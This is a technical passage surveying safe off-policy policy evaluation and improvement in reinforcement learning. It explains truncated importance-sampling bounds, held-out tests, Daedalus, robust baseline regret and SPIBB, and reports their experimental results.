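The proof uses the fact that lowering some values of a variable can only lower its mean. The truncated values lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them with c in place of b and gives a lower bound on their mean. The true mean of X, μ, is at least as high, so this bound also holds for μ. The largest possible weight no longer appears in the formula, so nobody has to calculate it.

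The full theorem allows a different threshold c_i for each run, which is useful when the records come from several behavior policies with very different weights. The proof divides each truncated value by its own threshold, so Z_i = Y_i/c_i lies between 0 and 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives a lower bound on the mean of the Z_i. Each Y_i has a mean of at most μ, so the mean of the Z_i is at most μ times the average of 1/c_i. Dividing the lower bound by that average gives a lower bound on μ. The proof requires only E[X_i] ≤ μ, so the theorem still holds when the records lack some of the new policy's actions.

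### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold c discards much of the return, while a high one enlarges the second term of the bound. With 95,000 runs and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.009 for c = 100 and about 0.9 for c = 10,000. The best c depends on the problem and the number of runs.

Thomas and colleagues split the records at random, using 1/20 to choose the threshold c and the remaining 19/20 to compute the bound. Trying many thresholds on all the data and keeping the highest bound would repeat the error of computing twenty lower bounds and reporting the best one. On the small part, they compute the mean and variance of the truncated values for each candidate c. They put these and the number of runs in the large part into the formula to predict the bound each c would give, then keep the c with the highest prediction. Since performance lies between 0 and 1, they never let c fall below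 1.

The split makes c independent of the runs that determine the bound, so a poor choice of c lowers the bound but leaves the guarantee exact. The fraction 1/20 came from preliminary experiments, and the paper calls the scheme ad hoc. In his later dissertation, Thomas used 1/5, reasoning that this wastes at most a fifth of the data.

The analyst can also choose a performance level and solve the formula for the confidence that the policy reaches it. Plotting this confidence for every level shows a manager the risk of a small loss as well as the chance of a large gain. Thomas warns that the stated confidence applies to each point on the curve separately, not to all of them at once. In 2015, researchers at Adobe were using these plots to evaluate new policies.

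### The mountain-car test

Mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car's engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so the car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. Thomas and colleagues used a simplified version with 20 decisions per run. They recorded 100,000 runs of a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a somewhat different policy.

The average importance-weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed value was about 316. The largest possible value was over a billion. Such a figure does not require very different policies, since a ratio of 2.9 at each of 20 decisions is enough to produce it. The four inequalities gave these 95% lower bounds:

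| Inequality | What the bound depends on, besides n and δ | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | Sample mean, largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample mean and variance, largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | All observed values | 0.055 |
| Theorem 1 | Mean and variance of truncated values, threshold c | 0.154 |

Performance cannot be below zero, so the first two bounds are worthless. Collecting enough data to make them useful would be impractical. Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 10²⁰ runs to reduce the margin to 0.1, and the empirical Bernstein inequality would need over 100 billion, even ignoring its variance term.

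Anderson's bound shows that about 0.4% of the runs supplied about 70% of the estimate. With 100,000 values and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0043, so the inequality in effect replaces the largest 430 or so values with zeros, which reduced the average from 0.191 to 0.055. Theorem 1 kept most of their contribution by capping them instead, with the best threshold at around 100. Its bound is still about a fifth below the sample mean.

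### The advertising test

The same paper includes a more realistic test in the advertising simulator. The behavior policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 decisions. A new policy from an in-house learning algorithm averaged about 0.086, or 12% more. These true values come from running each policy in the simulator a million times. A real company could not make this check without deploying the new policy.

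With 2 million recorded runs of the behavior policy, Theorem 1 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just above the old policy's performance. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22, even with up to 20 million runs. Thomas and colleagues remark that so small a guaranteed improvement may not justify the expense of changing policies. They collected 3 million more runs, and the bound rose to 0.0803. Finally they deployed the new policy in the simulator and added a million of its own runs, which raised the bound to about 0.081. (The paper prints 0.81, evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

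The guarantee therefore covered about 5% of the true improvement after 2 million runs and 40% after 5 million. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day could realistically collect this much data, but few hospitals ever could. When the bound is checked three times, the chance that at least one of the three values is too high could be as much as 15%.

Thomas later needed far fewer runs in a similar test. He built the simulator from another company's data, shortened the runs to 10 decisions, and used a per-decision estimator. Before applying the estimator, he subtracted the smallest possible reward from every reward so that no weighted value could be negative. Of 100,000 recorded runs, 90% came from the current policy and 10% from one that chose advertisements at random. The current policy's click rate was 0.432%, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.447%, and the new policy's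 true rate was about 0.496%. The company could have been confident of an improvement of at least 3%, and the real improvement was about 15%. Because Thomas made all these changes at once, we can't tell from this test which of them reduced the need for data.

In the dissertation's experiments, Theorem 1 usually gave the highest bounds of the exact methods. Anderson's inequality sometimes did better with few runs, but both bounds were then too low to be very useful. On the grid problem, Theorem 1 also beat the clipping method of Bottou and colleagues in every comparison that used the same importance-sampling estimator, even though the clipping method has a weaker guarantee.

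All the exact methods were more conservative than required. Setting δ = 0.05 allows up to 5% of bounds to exceed the true performance, but almost none did. In a separate test on artificial data with a long upper tail, Thomas drew a million samples at each sample size, and neither Theorem 1 nor Anderson's inequality produced any bound above the true mean. Student's t-test and the bootstrap give higher bounds and have error rates closer to 5%, but they do not guarantee that the rate stays within 5%.

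## Choosing a policy that must pass a held-out test, 2015

An importance-sampling bound such as Theorem 1 is valid for a policy that the analyst chose without looking at the records, but usually the analyst has to use those same records to find a better policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues show that this can raise the error rate even with only two policies. Suppose an algorithm tests both on the same data and returns one whose lower bound reaches ρ₋. If both policies have true returns below ρ₋, each test wrongly passes its policy with probability up to δ, and the algorithm errs if either test does. Its error rate can therefore be as high as 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the rate can reach 10% if the two errors never occur in the same dataset, or 9.75% if they are independent.

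Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Robust planning avoids it, but importance-sampling methods are exposed to it because each policy's bound can fail separately. A search through a continuous range of policies compares far more than two.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (*CSPI-MT*, 2024) measured the error rate of a policy search without a test. They simulated a treatment that was slightly harmful on average in every group a policy could single out, so no policy was better than treating nobody. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated gain replaced treating nobody with a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

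### One candidate, one test

Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by testing a single policy on data that played no part in choosing it. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, π_c.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on ρ(π_c) with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is at least ρ₋, return π_c. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

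Given the training set, π_c is a fixed policy, and the test runs are independent of it. If ρ(π_c) is at least ρ₋, returning π_c is not an error. If ρ(π_c) is below ρ₋, the algorithm returns π_c only when the bound is at least ρ₋. The bound is then higher than ρ(π_c), which happens with probability at most δ. This is true for every training set, so the overall error rate is at most δ. A careless search in step 2 makes failed tests more common, but it cannot raise the error rate above δ.

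Testing on four fifths of the data widens the bound's margin by only about 12%, because the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. The fraction is a rule of thumb, and Thomas lists the best way to divide the data as an open question.

### Finding a candidate that will pass

The policy with the highest estimated return may be a poor candidate. If its importance-weighted returns vary widely, its lower bound will be low and it will probably fail the test. The search therefore tries to predict the result of the test. For each policy π, it uses the training runs to calculate an estimated performance g(π), by weighted importance sampling, and a predicted lower bound L(π). The prediction takes the mean and variance from the training set but the number of runs from the test set. The search then looks for the policy that maximizes

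f(π) = g(π) if L(π) ≥ ρ₋, and f(π) = L(π) otherwise.

Among policies predicted to pass the test, the search picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one predicted to come closest.

Suppose there are 900 runs, with 180 for training and 720 for testing. Policy A has an estimated performance of 0.70, and its weighted returns have a standard deviation of 3. Policy B has an estimate of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 1. Using Student's t, the predicted lower bounds for 720 test runs are 0.52 for A and 0.56 for B. If ρ₋ is 0.55, the search picks B because only B should pass. Both should pass if ρ₋ is 0.50, so the search picks A, which has the higher estimate. A prediction based on only 180 runs would have put B's bound at 0.50, and neither policy would have been predicted to pass with ρ₋ at 0.55.

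With few training runs, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that did well on those particular runs by luck, predicts that it will pass easily, and then sees it fail. The user loses a chance to improve but does not receive a bad policy. To limit overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s).

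With α = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.4 must keep a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. If π₀ also generated the data, a small α also keeps the importance weights small. If π₀ chooses between two actions with equal probability, an unrestricted policy can have a probability ratio of 2 at each decision and a weight of about a million over 20 decisions. With α = 0.1, the ratio is at most 1.1 and the weight at most 6.7.

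A small α also limits how good the new policy can be, so the algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For each value of α, it finds the best mixture using all parts but one and calculates f on the part left out. It repeats this for every part, averages the values of f, and keeps the α with the highest average. It then searches for the best mixture with that α on the whole training set.

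### Three lower bounds for the test

The test can use any of three bounds. The bound in Theorem 1, based on truncated importance-weighted returns, is exact. The other two, Student's t and a form of the bootstrap, are approximate but usually tighter.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ, however the user sets its other parameters. A safe algorithm may assume only that the problem is a Markov decision process, possibly with part of the state hidden. A "semi-safe" algorithm would be safe except that it makes one further assumption, which is false but reasonable. The algorithm is safe when it uses Theorem 1 and semi-safe when it uses the approximate bounds. Thomas and colleagues also call a policy safe if the data show with confidence 1 − δ that its performance is at least ρ₋. A policy's safety in this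 sense describes what the data support, so the same policy may be safe given one dataset but not another.

Student's t gives the lower bound

X̄ − t · s/√n,

where X̄ is the average importance-weighted return, s is the sample standard deviation, and t is about 1.69 for 40 runs and 1.65 for 720 runs when δ = 0.05. The formula assumes that X̄ has a normal distribution, which may be far from true even with many runs if a few of them have enormous weights.

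Theorem 1 is much more cautious than Student's t. For policy B above, Student's t subtracts 0.06 from the estimate, while Theorem 1 with a threshold of c = 5 would subtract 0.17, even if truncation changed none of the values. Raising B's lower bound to 0.55 would take about 700 recorded runs in total with Student's t and about 3,400 with Theorem 1.

The lower bound from Student's t-test can itself be too cautious with importance-weighted returns. When a sample overestimates the mean, it is usually because of a few unusually high values. Those values also increase the sample standard deviation, s, which brings the bound back down.

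The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, is meant to correct for this. It draws 2,000 samples from the observed values, with replacement, and calculates the mean of each. A simple bootstrap would use the fifth percentile of these means as the 95% lower bound. BCa adjusts the percentile using the skewness of the data and the share of resampled means below the original mean. For 20 values with a skewness of 1.4, BCa uses about the eighth percentile instead, which gives a higher bound. BCa assumes that the resampled means represent the true distribution of the sample mean. Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly use it despite this assumption.

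They also tested the bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 artificial values with a long upper tail. Student's t had a low error rate on small samples that rose toward 5% as the samples grew, while BCa's error rate stayed around 5%. In the larger test in Thomas's dissertation, where the exact bounds never failed, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

BCa can be even less reliable when combined with weighted importance sampling, as in the approximate method of Thomas's dissertation. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that run's return. The estimate therefore reflects the behavior policy's return at first and moves toward the new policy's return only as runs accumulate. In grid tests where the new policy was worse than the behavior policy, the error rate with few runs was well above 5%.

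Thomas argues that this matters little for policy improvement, because the result is still a reasonable lower bound on the behavior policy's performance. If ρ₋ equals that performance, the bound will seldom reach ρ₋ by mistake. But a user who sets ρ₋ lower to allow some loss of return does not have this protection.

### Results in simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a four-by-four grid, on mountain car and on an advertising simulator. They set δ to 0.05 and ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. On mountain car, the algorithm never changed the policy when it used the exact bound with 50 recorded runs. It found improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. It needed fewer runs with Student's t than with the exact bound, and the fewest with BCa, as few as 50. With 5,000 runs, all three versions found an optimal policy.

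With 50 runs, only 40 are left for the test. The term in Theorem 1 that contains the threshold c is then more than 0.2, even at the lowest permitted threshold of 1, when returns range from 0 to 1. BCa avoids this term, but there is no proof that its error rate stays within 5%.

In the dissertation, Thomas ran a similar grid test with an initial policy whose performance was 0.22. With 50 runs, only BCa with cross-validation changed the policy. With 700 runs, every version improved it. Cross-validation helped the exact version greatly but slightly reduced the BCa version's return at 700 runs, because it kept the new policy closer to the old one than necessary. For advertising, Thomas reports that the approximate version found improvements with as few as 1,000 runs, although the smallest dataset in the accompanying plot has 10,000.

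Thomas and colleagues measured error rates by running the algorithm repeatedly, with new data each time. It never accepted a policy with a return below ρ₋ on the grid or in the advertising simulator. On mountain car, the error rate was below 0.6% with every bound, compared with the permitted 5%. These rates are reassuring, but the experiments were not a very hard test of the bounds, because an error requires a candidate worse than ρ₋, and such candidates are less common when the initial policy leaves much room for improvement.

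A simulation by Cho and colleagues is a harder test because no policy in it beats the baseline, so every change of policy is an error. They ran two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one with Hoeffding's inequality and one with Student's t, both adapted to compare a new policy directly with the baseline. Both kept the error rate below the chosen level for every level from 1% to 20%.

Cho and colleagues also measured how often the algorithm rejects good policies. Their problems involve a single decision, whether to treat a person, and each policy treats everyone whose score is above some cutoff. In the simulations where improvement was possible, at least half of the cutoffs beat the baseline, but the version that uses Hoeffding's inequality never accepted any. Cho and colleagues did not test Theorem 1, which might have done better.

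They propose two methods that keep the split of one fifth and four fifths and use a regression model of the outcomes to reduce the variance of the estimates. One tests a single cutoff, and the other tests several at once. At the 5% level, both accepted a new policy more than twice as often as the version with Student's t in two simulations, and 50% more often on data from a French trial of counseling for job seekers. Since the single-cutoff method also achieved these gains, much of the improvement did not come from testing several cutoffs. Both methods rely on large-sample approximations, so they are what Thomas and colleagues call semi-safe.

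A simple way to test k candidates is to use a failure probability of δ/k for each, which Thomas suggests studying in later work. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, this would increase the variance term of Theorem 1 by 27% and the term containing c by 62%. Cho and colleagues use the correlations between candidates to make a smaller correction. Two policies with similar cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their estimates tend to be too high in the same datasets, and testing both adds less risk than testing two unrelated policies.

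They also point out that the 2015 algorithm treats ρ₋ as known, although in practice it is often an estimate of the baseline's performance. If the estimate comes from 800 runs whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard error is 0.018, so it will be at least that much too low in about one dataset in six. A new policy could then correctly pass the test and still be slightly worse than the baseline. Cho and colleagues avoid this by putting the lower bound on the difference in performance between the two policies.

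### Daedalus: improving the policy repeatedly

If the user can deploy a policy that passes, its runs become new data for finding a still better one. Thomas and colleagues call their repeated algorithm Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who told Icarus to fly with caution. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only π₀. In each round, it does the following:

1. Run the accepted policy with the highest estimated performance β times, adding one fifth of the new runs to the training set and the rest to the test set.
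2. Search the training set for a candidate and test it as before.
3. If the candidate passes and its estimate is higher than that of every accepted policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Emptying the test set after every improvement keeps later tests valid, but testing then restarts with few runs, only 40 when β = 50. Daedalus2, the version that Thomas and colleagues recommend and used in their experiments, keeps all the test data.

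Daedalus2 keeps the test data from earlier rounds, which weakens the proof. The first round's test runs help determine whether the first candidate passes, and so which policy generates the second round's data. The second candidate is based partly on those data, and Daedalus2 then tests it partly on the first round's test runs. This candidate therefore depends on some of the data used to test it, so the importance-weighted returns may be biased estimates of its performance.

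Thomas and colleagues expect the bias to be small, because the old test runs influence later candidates mainly through a single pass-or-fail result. They judge that the exact bound is conservative enough to far outweigh this bias. Daedalus2 with the exact bound keeps its full guarantee until the first change of policy, because all the data up to then come from π₀.

Even for the original Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each round separately: the probability of accepting a policy below ρ₋ in any one round is at most δ. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one such policy is at most min(1, kδ), by the union bound. The 2015 paper gives 2δ instead. Thomas gave the correct figure in the dissertation and again in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017), which adds that the true limit may be lower. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1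 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether this formula still holds.

The guarantee weakens as the number of rounds grows. On mountain car, 900 runs in batches of 50 make 18 rounds. With δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad policy could be as high as 90% by the union bound, or 60% if the rounds are independent. The observed error rates were far lower, but a user who wants a proven 5% limit over all 18 rounds would have to set δ to about 0.003 in each.

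Repeated improvement made better use of the data than a single search. With 200 runs on mountain car, a single search using Student's t or BCa reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 without cross-validation reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Its later runs came from better policies, so they provided more information about how to improve further.

Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, has a stronger guarantee than Daedalus, which may never change the policy. If the present policy is far enough from the best one, conservative policy iteration will with high probability change it for the better. But when Thomas and colleagues tried it on the grid, it needed more than the roughly 1,400 runs in their plot to make one change. Thomas later stopped using the name "high confidence policy improvement", because it wrongly suggested that the 2015 algorithm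 guarantees an improvement.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that an algorithm that collects each batch with one policy tends to move in small steps and may miss better policies that act differently. Importance-sampling estimates vary least for candidates that resemble the policy that generated the data, so those candidates pass most easily. Their version learns several candidates in each round from resampled training data, tests each with Student's t, and divides the next batch of runs among all that pass.

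On a four-by-four grid with 40 runs per round, this version took 16 rounds on average to confirm an optimal policy, compared with 22 for an algorithm much like Daedalus2. It succeeded in all 50 trials, while the other failed in five. The error rate was well below 5%. However, Cohen and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted, so the chance of accepting at least one bad policy may be higher than δ.

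Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, use new test data in every round. This removes the bias in Daedalus2, but the risk of a false pass still accumulates. With a 5% error rate per round, the chance of at least one false pass in ten rounds can reach 40%. They also let standard learning algorithms train the new policy without constraining it to stay close to the behavior policy. On mountain car, they drew 300 runs per round and used only 20 for training. Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies better than the behavior policy, but the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling detected neither improvement. Bootstrap bounds that used a learned model of the environment, alone or combined with importance weights, detected both, in one case by the fourth round.

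## Keeping the existing policy where data are thin, 2016 to 2019

The 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. When it mixes an old policy with a new one, it uses the same proportion α in every state, although the data usually cover some states well and others hardly at all. Petrik and colleagues (2016) and Laroche and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to change the old policy only where the data support a change. Both groups estimate a model from the data and plan within it.

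### Comparing two policies in the same model

Robust planning can serve as a test of whether a new policy beats the baseline. The planner computes the new policy's worst-case performance over the ambiguity set 𝒫 and accepts the policy only if

min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) > max over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π_b, P).

The test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return, because the baseline's performance is uncertain too. Petrik and colleagues object that the two returns may come from different models, although only one model can be true. The baseline would fail this test against itself because its worst-case return is lower than its best-case return.

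In the example, the new policy and the baseline both pass through a state where they act alike and where the outcome is +10 or −10, depending on the model. The new policy earns 1 more at an earlier step, where nothing is uncertain. Its return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either model, but the test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10.

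Petrik and colleagues instead maximize the worst-case difference from the baseline:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_b, P) ].

They call this minimizing robust baseline regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the baseline. The baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If 𝒫 contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline with the same probability, and the slack ζ is zero.

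This objective can also choose differently from plain worst-case planning when there is no test. Suppose the example has a third policy, which avoids the uncertain state and always earns 0:

| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst case | Worst-case difference from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Better early step | 11 | −9 | −9 | 1 |
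| Avoids the uncertain state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Plain robust planning picks the policy that avoids the uncertain state, and that policy loses 10 relative to the baseline if model 1 is true. The regret objective picks the policy that is sure to gain 1.

Unlike in a rectangular robust MDP, the best policy under the regret objective may have to be randomized. In another example from the paper, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 under either model.

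### A hard problem and a shortcut

Petrik and colleagues prove that the regret problem is NP-hard even with rectangular sets and a fixed new policy, when only the minimum has to be found. In ordinary robust planning, the adversary can choose the worst transitions in each state separately. In the regret problem, it must choose a single model in which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well. Where both policies take the same action, a harmful transition lowers both returns. Whether it widens the gap depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the adversary's choices in other states.

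If the transition probabilities for the baseline's own actions are known exactly, the baseline's performance is the same in every model. Subtracting it then does not affect the choice of policy, and an ordinary robust planner can solve the problem in polynomial time. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues treats these probabilities as known by setting the radius of the ambiguity set to zero for every action the baseline takes and leaving the other radii unchanged. Following the baseline then carries no modeled risk, and the planner departs from it only where the gain holds even in the worst case.

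They make the assumption because the baseline usually generated the data, so its actions are well recorded, and because errors in transitions that both policies use tend to affect both returns similarly. But the guarantee does not hold if the baseline's transitions are uncertain. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline gives every action some probability, as it did in all their experiments, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the algorithm plans as if the estimated model were correct.

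Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows that represents customers using a website. Columns stand for stages of the visit and rows for qualities such as satisfaction. The baseline was the best policy for someone who ignores the rows. With few samples, the approximation improved on the baseline far more than the other methods did, while the best policy for the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The approximation did well without extra records of the baseline's actions, since the data came from a uniformly random policy.

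In a second test, the policy decided when to charge a battery and sell its energy. Engineers know the battery's physics well, so only the movement of prices between ten levels was uncertain. The baseline grouped the ten levels into three. The approximation gave the best results in most cases.

These results are averages over 40 runs on the grid and only five with the battery. Rare failures are hard to detect in so few runs, because a method that fails one time in five would have no failures in five runs about a third of the time.

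Later papers kept the idea of comparing a new policy with an existing one but used different algorithms. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximizes a lower bound on the difference in return between the new policy and the behavior policy. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this to any reference policy, whether or not it collected the data.

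### How SPIBB changes a policy

Laroche and colleagues avoid the worst-case calculation altogether. Their method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the resampling bootstrap used in held-out tests. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records.
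2. List the pairs that occur fewer than N∧ times, where N∧ is a threshold the user sets.
3. For every listed pair, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action in that state.
4. Assign the remaining probability so as to maximize performance in the estimated model.

Step 4 uses policy iteration, a standard planning method. It calculates the value of each action in the estimated model under the current policy. In each state, it then gives all the free probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value. The new policy changes the values, so the algorithm repeats the process until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy in the estimated model that keeps the copied probabilities. The algorithm takes about as long as ordinary planning.

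Suppose a state occurs 40 times in the records and N∧ is 10:

| Action | Times recorded | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Ordinary planning | SPIBB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary planning always takes action C, based on four observations. SPIBB keeps C's probability at 0.1 and moves A's probability to B. This raises the estimated value of the state from 5.1 to 6.3.

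If C's true value is 2 and the other estimates are right, ordinary planning gets 2, the baseline gets 4.4 and SPIBB gets 5.6. SPIBB's gain over the baseline is still 1.2, because both take C equally often and an error in C's value changes their returns by the same amount.

### The guarantee

The SPIBB policy π̂ meets the baseline form of the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, its true performance is at least ρ(π_b) − ζ. The slack is

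ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2SA·2^S/δ ) ) − [ ρ(π̂, P̂) − ρ(π_b, P̂) ].

V_max is the largest possible magnitude of a return, γ is the discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. ρ(π̂, P̂) and ρ(π_b, P̂) are the performances of π̂ and π_b in the estimated model P̂.

The term before the minus sign allows for errors in the model. The square root in it is nearly the same as the Weissman radius for a pair with N∧ visits, with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm because the rewards are estimated too. A model error of that size can change a policy's performance by up to 2V_max/(1 − γ) times that error. The comparison involves two policies, so the 2 becomes a 4.

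The bracketed term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It cannot be negative, because SPIBB can choose the baseline itself. If the predicted improvement exceeds the allowance for error, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ.

Petrik and colleagues' bound for ordinary planning depends on the largest error anywhere in the model. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, that error would have been 2, the maximum possible L1 distance, so the bound would have been uninformative. In SPIBB's bound, the user's threshold N∧ replaces the smallest count in the data. A higher threshold reduces the allowance for error but leaves fewer state-action pairs where the policy can change.

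The proof can leave out the poorly recorded pairs because it treats them as part of the environment. If an agent takes a well-recorded action, then two rare ones, and then reaches another well-recorded choice, the proof counts everything between the two well-recorded choices as a single long transition. The records contain at least N∧ examples of what follows each well-recorded action, including any rare actions the baseline went on to take. Since the new policy takes those rare actions with the same probabilities as the baseline, the examples apply to it as well.

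This argument requires that the baseline policy generated the data and that its action probabilities are known. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) relaxes the second requirement by proving similar bounds for a baseline estimated from the data.

The bound is very loose. On the 25-state grid that Laroche and colleagues used, the allowance for error is above 50 even with N∧ = 100, although no return exceeds 1. A useful guarantee would need a threshold in the millions. Their experiments use far smaller thresholds, so the good results are empirical and the proof does not guarantee them.

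### A relaxed version without a proof

SPIBB keeps a rare action even if the few records of it suggest it is bad. Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed version, in which the probability of a rare action may fall but not rise. If action C in the table had an estimated value of 2, SPIBB would still take it one time in ten, while the relaxed version would drop it and always take B. If the estimate were 9, both would take C one time in ten.

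The relaxed version loses the guarantee. Four outcomes are weak evidence for either dropping or adopting an action, and once the two policies take C at different rates, an error in its estimated value no longer cancels when they are compared. A policy that drops rare actions also collects no more data about them, which matters if the user plans several rounds of improvement. The relaxed version still did better than the original in most of the tests.

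### Measuring the worst 1% of datasets

A high average return can hide a few policies that perform very badly. Laroche and colleagues therefore generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on each one, and calculated the policy's true performance in the simulator. They report the mean over all 100,000 policies and the mean over the worst 1,000, which is called the 1% conditional value at risk (CVaR).

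If the worst-1% mean is at least as high as the baseline's performance, no more than 1% of the datasets led to a policy worse than the baseline. The reverse is not true, because the measure reflects how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. A few very bad policies can pull the mean below the baseline even when failures are rarer than 1%. The measure describes variation between datasets, not between runs of one policy, and researchers can compute it only in simulation.

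SPIBB had four competitors:

- Basic RL finds the best policy for the estimated model.
- The robust MDP method maximizes worst-case performance over an ambiguity set.
- The reward-adjusted MDP, which Petrik and colleagues also described, lowers the reward of each action according to how rarely the data include it.
- High-confidence policy improvement uses importance sampling and Student's t.

In theory, the robust and reward-adjusted methods return their new policy only if it passes a safety test against the baseline. The new policies never passed, so both methods would have returned the baseline every time. For the robust method on the grid, this held for all datasets with fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Laroche and colleagues therefore reported the new policies even though they had failed the test. They also replaced the theoretical reward penalty, about 100 divided by the square root of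 the count, with 0.003 divided by the same square root. As a result, both methods ran without a meaningful guarantee, as SPIBB did.

### Results on small problems

The first problem is a five-by-five grid. The agent moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. With γ = 0.95, the baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. The datasets contain between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

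On average, the reward-adjusted method and relaxed SPIBB did best, with the original SPIBB close behind. In the worst 1% of datasets, relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline, while the reward-adjusted method fell below it when data were scarce. The original SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and ten trajectories. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but fell well short of the best policy.

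Basic RL improved on the baseline on average, but its worst-1% results were poor even with some very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset may include them only once or twice. If a move was recorded only once and succeeded, the estimated model gives it a success probability of 1, and the planner may choose a route that depends on it. The robust method did worse still. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero, and never headed for the goal.

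The reward-adjusted method was also hard to tune. With a penalty constant of 0.004 or more, it avoided the goal as the robust method did, and with 0.002 or less, it behaved like Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues found 0.003 by trying many settings in the simulator, which a user with only a fixed set of records cannot do. SPIBB worked over a much wider range of thresholds.

When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead of the baseline, SPIBB still outperformed the others, although its proof no longer applied. It was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories. The original version did slightly better than the relaxed one. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed version normally benefits because the baseline tends to take better actions than average, an advantage that disappears with random data.

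Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with baselines of varying quality. A baseline only a tenth of the way from random to optimal performance was easy to beat. Basic RL and the reward-adjusted method did best there, even in the worst 1%, while SPIBB was too cautious when data were few and so earned less return. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way to optimal, only SPIBB produced policies that they judged safe in the worst 1%.

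Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), using 10,000 datasets per method. They tested the methods on random environments and on a problem in which a boat earns more the closer it floats to a waterfall, but must start again if it goes over. Methods that lower the value of uncertain actions had the best average performance. Methods that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. Within that group, both 2019 versions of SPIBB were the weakest, behind variants of *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual limit on changes.

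### Neural networks and unsafe baselines

Counting works only if the same states recur. To handle continuous states, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. They replaced exact counts with pseudo-counts, in which a recorded example of the same action adds almost 1 if its state is very close to the current one and nothing if it is a distance of 1 or more away.

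They tested this on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. Its nine actions combine forward, backward or no thrust along each axis. The reward is higher the closer it lands to a target corner, and −1 if it goes too fast. Each dataset contained 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. For each setting, they trained 300 networks and reported the mean performance and the performance of the worst 10%.

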